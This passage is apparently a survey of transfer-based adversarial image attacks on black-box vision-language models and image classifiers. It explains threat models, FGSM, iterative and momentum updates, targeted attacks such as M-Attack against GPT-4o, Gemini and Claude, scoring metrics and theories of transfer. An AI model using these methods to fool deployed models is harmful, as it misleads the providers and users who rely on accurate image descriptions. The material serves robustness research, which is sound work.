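# Transfer of adversarial images to black-box vision-language models, from SSA-CWA to M-Attack and its successors

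## Adversarial images, surrogate models and how an attack is scored

An adversarial image is a picture altered with small, calculated pixel changes so that a machine-learning model misreads it. The altered picture can look the same as the original to a person. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph by changing each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

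The same altered picture often fools several models, including models its maker had no access to. Researchers call this transfer. Keeping a commercial model secret therefore doesn't fully protect it, because an attacker can compute the pixel changes on a freely available model and send the finished picture to the company's. Since 2023 researchers have tried this on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, used a method named SSA-CWA to make Google's Bard chatbot describe pictures wrongly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, which pushes models such as GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude towards describing a different picture chosen by the attacker. Researchers compare most later attacks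 on commercial VLMs with M-Attack.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker that security researchers state in advance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to VLMs by specifying the attacker's knowledge, goal and means. An attacker with white-box access has the model's design and weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read the text that comes back, like any user of a commercial VLM.

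An attacker changes the image's pixels, and these changes together are called the perturbation. A colour image stores three values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, and the budget, written ε, is the most that any one value may change. Nearly all the studies allow 16, about 6% of the range. The largest single change in a perturbation is called its L∞ norm. Because the limit applies to each value separately, a perturbation may change every value in the image by the full 16. How visible that is depends on the attack.

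In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model with known weights, and then tests the image on the victim. A query attack uses the victim's replies to compute the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding many slight random changes to an image, submitting each version, and measuring how close each reply came to the text they wanted. They averaged the results to estimate which pixel changes helped. Such attacks are older than VLMs. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes one on Google Cloud Vision, a labelling service that returned probabilities with its labels. The attack used those probabilities to remove the top three labels, and in one example labels for weapons replaced labels for camera equipment.

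Queries take time and money for every image, and a chatbot that returns only sentences gives much poorer feedback than a list of probabilities. A transfer attack needs no queries, but it depends on the surrogate resembling the victim, which the attacker cannot check. Some methods combine transfer with queries, so a fair comparison has to separate them from pure transfer methods. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) does this by testing one version of its attack against pure transfer methods and another against methods that use the victim's feedback.

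### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers) called embeddings. It is usually a transformer, the type of network also used in language models, and it first cuts the image into square patches. An image H pixels high and W wide gives HW/P² patches of side P, in the notation of *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026). At 224 by 224 pixels, a patch size of 32 gives 49 patches and a patch size of 14 gives 256. The patch size appears in model names such as ViT-B/32, where "ViT" stands for vision transformer, "B" for the base size and 32 for the patch size.

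The connector converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the open model LLaVA with a very simple connector, a single matrix W. It multiplies the encoder's vectors Z by W to produce H = W·Z, where the vectors in H have the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes them in one sequence with the user's question. Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team (2025), has the same three parts, but its connector is a small network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual vectors into one. Qwen3-VL also feeds vectors from intermediate layers of the encoder into the first layers of the language model.

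In such a design, the language model never receives the pixels. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the visual vectors in Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the same series, as entering the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token" (a token is a word or part of one). If a perturbation moves the vectors of a castle to where those of two men would normally lie, the language model has little information to correct them with, and it can reason soundly to a wrong answer. When Zhao and colleagues gave adversarial images to the open model MiniGPT-4, its answers to follow-up questions were wrong as well.

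The usual surrogates are encoders from the CLIP family. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI presented CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned pictures to match each picture with its caption. In each batch, training raises the similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. As a result, a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" have similar embeddings, as do two different photographs of dogs.

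The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

CLIP is a promising surrogate partly because many VLMs contain a similar encoder. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder whose weights Liu and colleagues left unchanged, and the encoder in Qwen3-VL started from SigLIP 2, another public encoder trained on images and text. The internals of GPT-4o and Claude are not public. Some recent VLMs have no separate encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) examined several of these, including Gemma 4 12B and NEO, which pass patches of pixels to the language model through a light embedding layer. These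 models have no direct counterpart to the encoder that a perturbation targets, although earlier work that Ge and colleagues cite found that the models' first layers take over the encoder's job.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Ideally the attacker would look for the smallest perturbation that makes the victim return a chosen description. Li and colleagues write the problem down in that form and then set it aside as intractable. In its place they choose a target image that fits the description, and solve a problem that involves only the surrogate:

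maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(t) ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the original image, δ the perturbation, t the target image and f the surrogate's encoder. The attack can change each pixel value by at most 16, and within that limit it makes the direction of the image's embedding as similar as possible to that of the target's. An attacker who only wants the description to be wrong doesn't need a target. For such an attack, Dong and colleagues maximised the squared distance ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖², summed over several surrogate encoders, under the same limit.

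Because CLIP can compare pictures with sentences, the attacker could also move the image towards the embedding of a target sentence. Zhao and colleagues tried both kinds of target. On the surrogate ViT-B/32, aiming at the sentence gave a similarity to that sentence of 0.570, against 0.302 for aiming at a picture of what it describes. On the victims, aiming at the picture worked better. They scored each victim's reply by its similarity to the target sentence, measured with CLIP's text encoders. MiniGPT-4's replies scored 0.417 on unaltered images, 0.443 when the attack aimed at the sentence and 0.522 when it aimed at the picture. A better fit to the surrogate therefore did not guarantee better transfer. Further refinement with queries to MiniGPT-4 raised its score to 0.614. LLaVA's score barely changed under either transfer attack (0.397 and 0.400, from 0.388), even though its own encoder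 is a CLIP model.

To solve the problem the attacker needs the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which the score changes as that value rises. Computing it means working backwards through the layers of the network, which takes the weights, and this is why a surrogate is necessary at all. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel value by the full budget in that direction:

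δ = ε · sign(gradient)

Suppose a picture has three grey pixels, A = 100, B = 120 and C = 90, and a surrogate scores the description the attacker wants as 0.5A − 0.2B + 0.1C. The score starts at 50 − 24 + 9 = 35. The gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), so with a budget of 16 per pixel, the attack raises A and C by 16 and lowers B by 16, giving 116, 104 and 106. The new score is 58 − 20.8 + 10.6 = 47.8, a gain of 12.8. Pixel C has little influence but still moves by the full 16, because the budget applies to each pixel separately. If the signs are chosen at random instead, the average gain over all eight combinations is zero. For example, raising A and B and lowering C gains 8 − 3.2 − 1.6 = 3.2.

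The effect is modest with three pixels, but many changes that are individually too small to matter can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that for a linear model like this one, the gain is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixel values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with the same average weight the gain would be 50,176 times as large, even though no value moves by more than 16.

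Encoders are not linear, though, and a gradient is accurate only near the point where the attacker computed it. Most attacks therefore take many small steps. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form:

new δ = Clip( old δ + α · sign(gradient) )

The step size α is normally smaller than the budget, the attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, and Clip cuts back any change that has gone past ε. To see the difference, suppose that pixel C helps only until it reaches 98 and does harm beyond that, so that its contribution is −0.05(C − 98)² in place of 0.1C. The score now starts at 22.8. FGSM sends C from 90 to 106, as far above 98 as it began below, and ends at 34.0. Steps of 4 do better:

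| Step | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 120 | 90 | 22.8 |
| 1 | 104 | 116 | 94 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 108 | 112 | 98 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 112 | 108 | 98 | 34.4 |
| 4 | 116 | 104 | 98 | 37.2 |
| 5 | 116 | 104 | 98 | 37.2 |

Pixel C stops at 98, where its gradient is zero. At the fifth step, A and B would move to 120 and 100, but clipping returns them to the edge of the budget.

### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

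An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong description, while a targeted attack must produce a description that fits the target. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, altered a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair, using a sketch of a Porsche 911 as the target, and the open model BLIP-2 captioned the result "a pencil drawing of sports car is shown".

The targeted version is much harder. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports both rates for a range of attacks on open models. Against UniDiffuser, M-Attack produced a wrong description for 73.3% of images and the target's description for 23.1%. Another attack, OPS, achieved 94.4% and 52.3%. The reason may be that a picture has countless wrong descriptions, so moving its embedding far enough in almost any direction will reach one of them. A targeted perturbation has to move the embedding to one particular region in the victim model,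 whose embeddings the attacker cannot see. The same perturbation must therefore make the picture resemble the target in both the surrogate and the victim, as well as disturb the original in both.

Untargeted attacks are more complicated against VLMs than against classifiers. A classifier has one correct label per image, so the attacker can simply lower that label's probability. A VLM can describe an image correctly in many ways, and if an attack suppresses one description, the model may produce another that is equally true. For this reason, when Dong and colleagues attacked whole surrogate VLMs and not just encoders, they optimized the image to make the models produce a fixed target sentence, although any wrong main object would have counted as success.

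### How studies count a success

Scoring is simple for classifiers. Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate as the share of adversarial images that fool the victim, out of those that already fool the surrogate. A VLM answers in sentences, so scoring requires a rule for when an answer is wrong enough to count as a success. Every study calls its result the attack success rate (ASR), but the rule varies between studies.

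Dong and colleagues asked the victim model to describe the image and counted an attack as successful only when the model got the main object wrong. They did not count invented details or errors in colour, number or background as successes, and they recorded refusals separately. This rule suits untargeted attacks. Li and colleagues object that it leaves "main object" undefined, so the result depends partly on the evaluator's judgement.

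Li and colleagues use two automated measures for targeted attacks. One is the judge score, which papers usually call GPTScore. The victim model captions both the adversarial image and the target image, and a language model, in a separate request, rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as successful if the score is above 0.3. This threshold is lenient, because the judge's instructions assign scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to captions that share a general theme but describe different things, and require the same subject only for scores of 0.5 or higher.

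Their other measure, the keyword matching rate (KMR), uses keywords that people wrote for each target image, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o checks the victim's description for each keyword and accepts near-synonyms, such as "chew" for "bite". Li and colleagues checked a fifth of its output by hand. They report the share of images for which the description matches at least 0.25 of the keywords, at least 0.5, and all of them. If the victim describes a child sitting at a table with a birthday cake, "kid" and "cake" match but "eating" does not. Two of the three keywords match, so the image passes at 0.25 and 0.5 and fails at 1.0. If the victim instead described a garden fence that was not in the original picture, the image would fail at every level, though it would count as a success under the 2023 rule.

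The original images nearly always come from a competition on adversarial attacks and defences held with the machine-learning conference NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS). Dong and colleagues drew 100 of them at random. Li and colleagues also took 100, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and ran a larger check on 1,000, for which they used only the judge score because labelling so many targets by hand was too laborious. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which introduces M-Attack's successor, M-Attack-V2, reduces the manual labelling by using human-written keywords for 100 targets and keywords written by GPT-6 Astra for the other 900. It also adds chest X-rays and overhead photographs, which differ greatly from the everyday scenes in the competition set. In October 2026, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* still used originals from the competition,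 with targets from MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned photographs.

A shared set makes studies easier to compare, but 100 images is a small sample. A measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way from the choice of images alone.

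## Early transfer between image classifiers and the explanations for it

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that coined the term "adversarial examples", already reported transfer. The researchers split the 60,000 training pictures in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layers as A but learned from the other half. For each test picture, the researchers searched for the smallest change that made A give a wrong label, then showed the altered picture to B and C. They also tried larger changes in the same directions, and random noise. The strength of a change is the typical change per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

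| Change to the pictures | Strength | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change, enlarged | 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

C misread about 2% of unaltered pictures, so noise hardly affected it. But it misread 43% of the pictures with the enlarged changes, though it shared no training pictures with A. Adversarial images therefore could not be just accidents of one network's training. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images were rare but lay close to almost every picture, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Szegedy and colleagues did not explain why different networks share them.

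### Classifiers on other companies' servers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tried the attack on classifiers they could reach only over the internet. Using ordinary customer accounts, they had MetaMind, Amazon and Google each train a digit classifier on MNIST. To build a surrogate, they used the victim classifier to label 100 to 150 digits and trained a network on those labels. They then shifted each image in the direction that most changed the network's output, used the victim to label the shifted images, and retrained the network.

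MetaMind's classifier misread 84.24% of the adversarial digits computed on such a surrogate. The researchers built another surrogate starting from digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It labelled only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but MetaMind still misread 78.72% of the adversarial digits computed on it. A poor classifier can evidently still be a useful surrogate for an attacker. Against Amazon and Google, the researchers used a surrogate based on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with 800 queries to each service. Amazon misread 96.19% of the adversarial digits and Google 88.94%, compared with about 8% of unaltered digits.

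These conditions were easier than those of the later attacks on VLMs. The budget was 0.3 of the pixel range, nearly five times the usual 16 out of 255, which is tolerable only because the digits are almost pure black and white. The method also combined transfer with queries. The researchers had supplied the victims' training data themselves, although the attack didn't use it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that the Google service in that attack trained models on a customer's data, whereas Google Cloud Vision was already trained.

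### Photographs, chosen labels and ensembles

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved from digits to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used five public classifiers: ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They selected 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, and for each they picked a target label far in meaning from the true one. They computed adversarial images on one classifier and tested them on the others. Then they computed images on four classifiers at once and tested them on the fifth.

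| Victim | Any wrong label, one surrogate | Any wrong label, four surrogates | Target label, one surrogate | Target label, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

With one surrogate, untargeted attacks transferred readily, but targeted ones almost never did. A shared design did not help much, since images computed on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than images computed on the other two ResNets did. With an ensemble of four surrogates, targeted attacks succeeded on up to 46% of the photographs. The rationale for ensembles is that a perturbation that works on several models at once is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

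The targeted ensemble images were altered more than the single-surrogate ones, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 per pixel value against about 23. The larger changes do not explain the improvement, because single-surrogate attacks with changes of about 31 still reached the target label at most 5% of the time. All these changes exceed what later studies allow, since a budget of 16 also caps the root-mean-square change at 16. The size of the change strongly affected untargeted attacks. When Liu and colleagues used changes of only 1 to 2, the victim models still labelled at least 84% of the images correctly.

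Liu et al. also submitted adversarial images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service, without querying it to build a surrogate. They knew nothing of its model or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. Of the targeted images computed on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the true content, and 2% received labels close to the target. For images computed on the ensemble, the figures were 76% and 18%. A photograph of rose hips with the target "stupa", a Buddhist shrine, was labelled "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The researchers judged closeness to the target by eye, so the 18% is approximate. Later targeted attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini likewise computed images on surrogate models and submitted them to a commercial system.

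The share of adversarial images that transfer varies widely between pairs of models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), an account of the NIPS 2017 contest, reports a range from a few percent to almost 100%. An explanation of transfer has to account for this variation and the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks, as well as why transfer happens at all.

### Near-linear models with similar weights

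Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. They rejected the idea of scattered pockets because separately trained networks would have no reason to have pockets in the same places. In a linear model, a perturbation raises the score whenever its dot product with the weights is positive, so many directions work. They thought that networks behave almost linearly, and that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the data would produce. Different samples of the data produce nearly the same linear classifier. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regression models that have similar-looking weights despite being trained on different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s.

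To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial digits on a maxout network, which is built from linear pieces, and gave them to a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network scores a picture by its distance from stored examples and is far less linear. When both the maxout network and the other model got a digit wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Linear behaviour therefore seems to explain a good part of the agreement. Random choices among the nine wrong digits would match about 11% of the time, so the RBF network's agreement also needs explaining. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to a linear component in that network too, and acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

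Liu and colleagues found evidence against the hypothesis for larger models. If two networks had similar weights, their gradients for the same photograph should point in similar directions. But the average cosine between the gradients of the five classifiers tested was only 0.01 to 0.04, so the gradients were almost at right angles.

A worked example shows that such a small cosine can still matter. Suppose that the surrogate and the victim are both linear, with one weight for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image. Every weight has the same size c and differs only in sign, and the signs of the two models agree on 51% of the inputs. The cosine between their weights is then 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, in the middle of the range that Liu and colleagues measured. The attacker moves every value by ε = 16/255 in the direction that the surrogate's weights indicate. On 51% of the inputs this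 raises the victim's score, and on 49% it lowers it:

net change = (0.51 − 0.49) × 150,528 × (16/255) × c ≈ 189c

Random signs would cancel almost completely. Their sum typically differs from zero by the square root of the number of inputs:

typical change from random signs = √150,528 × (16/255) × c ≈ 24c

The transferred perturbation thus moves the victim's score by 189c, almost eight times as far as random noise of the same size, and always in the direction the attacker wants. An attacker who knew the victim's weights could move the score by about 9,445c, fifty times as far. The transferred perturbation changes the victim's answer only if the score started within 189c of the decision threshold.

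The example also leaves out other features of real attacks. Real weights differ in size, so agreement on a few influential pixels can count for more than agreement on thousands of others. Papernot and colleagues found something similar when they compared the signs of the surrogate's gradients with those of a victim they had trained. The signs agreed most often in the centre of the picture, where the digit is, and adversarial images from surrogates with less agreement transferred less well. The example has only one score, whereas a targeted attack must raise one label's score above all the others. Pixel values already near 0 or 255 cannot always move the full distance. The gradient of a real network also changes as the image changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), which computes exactly where a network's linear pieces begin and end, shows that the path from an original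 image to its adversarial version crosses many of them. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image, although neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes.

Above all, the example assumes that the signs agree slightly more often than chance without giving a reason.

### Overlapping adversarial directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many different directions lead to a wrong answer, and how many of those directions two models share. Their method relies on a geometric result. If a perturbation works whenever it achieves at least a fraction α of the effect of an equally large step along the gradient, then about 1/α² mutually orthogonal directions work. For example, if a fifth of the effect is enough, there are about 25 such directions.

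On MNIST, with two fully connected networks, the researchers found an average of 44.28 such directions that fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of them also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate in 99% of cases and the victim in 89%. Adversarial images therefore fill a broad region, much of which the two networks share. The overlap was far smaller for two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture and were then the standard design for photographs. An average of 2.24 out of 15.18 directions transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the victim 63% of the time.

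*PubDef* (2023) later gave partial support. It took three small photographs, each with 264 adversarial versions computed on various public models, and looked for a few directions that would account for most of the variation among the perturbations. It found some sign of such directions for perturbations computed on models trained to resist attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far a digit had to move to reach each model's decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. For two networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the victim's boundary was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. Their perturbations had a length of 5, so they went well past both. This would explain why the enlarged changes of Szegedy and colleagues transferred so much better than the smallest ones, which barely crossed the surrogate's boundary.

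Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in photographs. They varied one picture of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and mapped the labels that five classifiers gave. The regions where the models recognised the fish had closely matching outlines. Outside those regions, the models gave different wrong labels, which is consistent with targeted attacks being harder. No model gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels on the plane formed by these two directions, so most target labels did not appear there.

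However, overlap is closer to a description of transfer than a cause. Tramèr and colleagues constructed each direction to have some component along the surrogate's gradient, so the count partly measures how well the two models' gradients agree. Like the linear account, overlap doesn't explain why separately trained models should resemble each other.

### Predictive features that people do not notice

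Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the answer in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

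It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. For instance, a faint texture might favour the correct class by 0.3 on average, but a small perturbation that shifts its value by 0.5 would bring it to −0.2, which favours the wrong class. Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses these shared features will affect both models.

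The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues chose a random class for each training picture, perturbed the picture almost invisibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and then relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person the whole set looks mislabelled. A new classifier trained on this set nevertheless labelled unaltered photographs with good accuracy. Since the visible content had almost no connection with the labels, the classifier must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

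In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a classifier that resists attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with considerable resistance. When they rebuilt the images from the features of an ordinary classifier, the newly trained classifier had good accuracy but almost no resistance. The vulnerability therefore came at least partly from the data.

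Two earlier experiments by Tramèr and colleagues fit this account well. In one, they computed a perturbation without a model, by taking the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST. Adding it to the digits cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39% and that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 76%. All three models were therefore sensitive to a direction computed from the data alone.

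The other experiment made transfer fail. A linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel values, both distinguished 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of adversarial digits transferred between them. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every picture so that their values had opposite signs in 3s and matching signs in 7s. Only the quadratic model could use this difference, because detecting it requires multiplying the two pixel values. Both models remained easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other. Adversarial images therefore transfer only if both models are vulnerable and rely on the same features.

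Non-robust features cannot explain all adversarial images. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed some from which a new model learns nothing that holds for ordinary pictures. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues also do not measure how much of transfer comes from shared features. Researchers disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses the possibility that they are fine patterns spread over the whole image, which people cannot perceive, and whether they belong to the world or are artefacts. The answer matters little to an attacker as long as the surrogate and the victim both use the features.

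### Alignment, complexity and sensitivity

Shared features explain why models might resemble each other, but they do not predict which surrogate will work on which victim. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for this. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss, a measure of its error, and let ĝ be the surrogate's. The attacker takes a step of length ε along ĝ. If the victim is roughly linear over that distance, its loss rises by

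ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g)

The victim's sensitivity is the length of its gradient, ‖g‖, which measures how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input. The cosine is the gradient alignment between the two models. An attacker who knows the victim can step along g itself, which makes the cosine 1. Alignment is therefore the fraction of the direct attack's effect that remains after transfer. In the linear example above, this fraction is 0.02, which matches the ratio of 189c to 9,445c.

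Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST 8s and 9s. They trained surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 digits, using six kinds of classifier, from linear models to neural networks and random forests. Each kind had a more complex version, which could fit the data closely, and a simpler one, which training constrained to smoother functions. They repeated the experiment ten times. When the gradients of a surrogate and victim were better aligned, their perturbations were more similar, and the transferred attack came closer to doing as much damage as a direct attack on the victim. Both correlations were statistically significant. The main findings also held for detecting malicious Android apps.

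More complex victims had larger gradients and were easier to fool than simpler victims of the same kind. Simpler surrogates, however, produced attacks that transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the training data. A complex surrogate's loss has many small irregularities that depend on its particular training sample, and an attack that exploits one may fail on a victim that lacks it. A simple surrogate has smoother gradients that resemble those of more victims.

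This is the most useful of the early accounts for predicting results, but it has weaknesses. The tasks had only two classes. Sensitivity and complexity can be compared only between models of the same kind. Alignment depends on the victim's gradient, which nobody outside the company can compute for a commercial model. The formula also predicts the rise in loss, not the success rate. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the alignment was a few hundredths, yet most untargeted images transferred. One likely reason is that a large perturbation affects the surrogate far more than is needed to fool it, so even a small fraction of that effect is enough to change the victim's answer. Their images were also made in many steps, while the formula describes a single step.

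### Theory and evidence from 2025

Recent theory extends these ideas from pairs of models to populations of models. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a limit on how badly an attack can do on unseen victims. The limit depends mainly on how well the attack does on the surrogates, how quickly that success disappears when the image changes slightly, and how much the surrogates differ from the victims as a population. Further terms account for the limited number of surrogates and the size of the region considered. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also connects transfer with success that is stable under small changes, an idea behind SSA-CWA.

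The third part plays a similar role to alignment in Demontis and colleagues' formula. It would be small if, for example, the surrogates and the victim had similar image encoders. The theorem gives a reason to use varied surrogates and seek stable solutions, but an attacker cannot calculate the limit for GPT-4o or Claude because the difference between the surrogates and the victim is unknown.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) tests how the choice of surrogate affects transfer, using 36 image classifiers that include both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Some had ordinary training and others had adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial images with their correct labels. With a budget of 16, images made with the adversarially trained surrogates transferred significantly better.

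That agrees with Demontis and colleagues' preference for smooth surrogates. It is harder to reconcile with a simple reading of Ilyas and colleagues. If transfer depended entirely on non-robust features, attacks made on a surrogate that had learned to ignore them should transfer less well. A possible explanation is that an attack on such a surrogate has to alter more robust features, such as visible shapes, which nearly every model uses. Some of the comparisons also used adversarially trained victims, which should share features with surrogates trained the same way.

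## Techniques that raise transfer between image classifiers

A perturbation can overfit its surrogate, relying on that model's peculiarities and failing on other models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, gives an example using adversarial images computed on the convolutional network ResNet-50 with a budget of 16. An attack that took a series of small steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images, compared with 49.2% for an attack that took one full-size step. On VGG-16, however, the small-step attack succeeded on only 36.5% of the images and the single-step attack on 54.6%.

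If the problem is overfitting, methods that help models generalise should also help perturbations transfer. Researchers have tried steadier optimisation, more varied inputs and several surrogates at once. They have also attacked a network's intermediate features instead of its final output. Most of this work uses untargeted attacks, which raise the surrogate's loss L on the correct label.

### Steadier steps

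The ordinary iterative attack computes a new gradient at each step and discards the old ones. The momentum attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g:

new g = μ · old g + gradient / ‖gradient‖₁

new δ = Clip( old δ + α · sign(new g) )

Dividing by ‖gradient‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives every step the same weight, and μ sets how much of the old total to keep. If the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 0.3, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.2 over four steps, the ordinary attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down, and the pixel ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running total is 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, so the momentum attack moves the pixel up four times.

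*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which introduced the method, argues that a single large step underfits the surrogate because the network is not linear over that distance. Small steps follow each gradient greedily and can get stuck at a poor local maximum, where no small change raises the loss further. Momentum can carry the perturbation past such points. The method won both the targeted and untargeted attack contests at the NIPS 2017 competition, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

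Momentum only partly solves the problem. According to the 2019 review, the momentum attack's success levels off with more steps, while the ordinary attack's success falls. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a comparison of 30 transfer attacks, found that momentum attacks also got worse when run for longer than their designers had recommended. They attribute this to the build-up of old gradients, since smaller steps or an occasional reset of the total largely restored the success rate. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*, found that gradients computed close to the original image transfer best, while those from later steps increasingly reflect the surrogate.

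Variance tuning makes the steps steadier by looking at nearby images. It computes

V = average gradient at random points around x + δ, minus the gradient at x + δ

and adds V to the gradient before the momentum step. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the gradient at x + δ then cancels, leaving just the average gradient of the neighbourhood. In the version that Guo and colleagues give, V comes from the previous step, so the cancellation is only approximate.

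Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, compared variance tuning with plain gradient averaging over the same kind of noise, using the same number of gradients. Plain averaging was the stronger attack. Variance tuning does improve transfer, but the gain probably comes from averaging over varied inputs and not from the variance term.

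### Varied inputs

Random resizing, introduced in 2019, shrinks or enlarges the image slightly and pads it to a fixed size before computing the gradient:

new δ = Clip( old δ + α · sign( gradient of L(T(x + δ)) ) )

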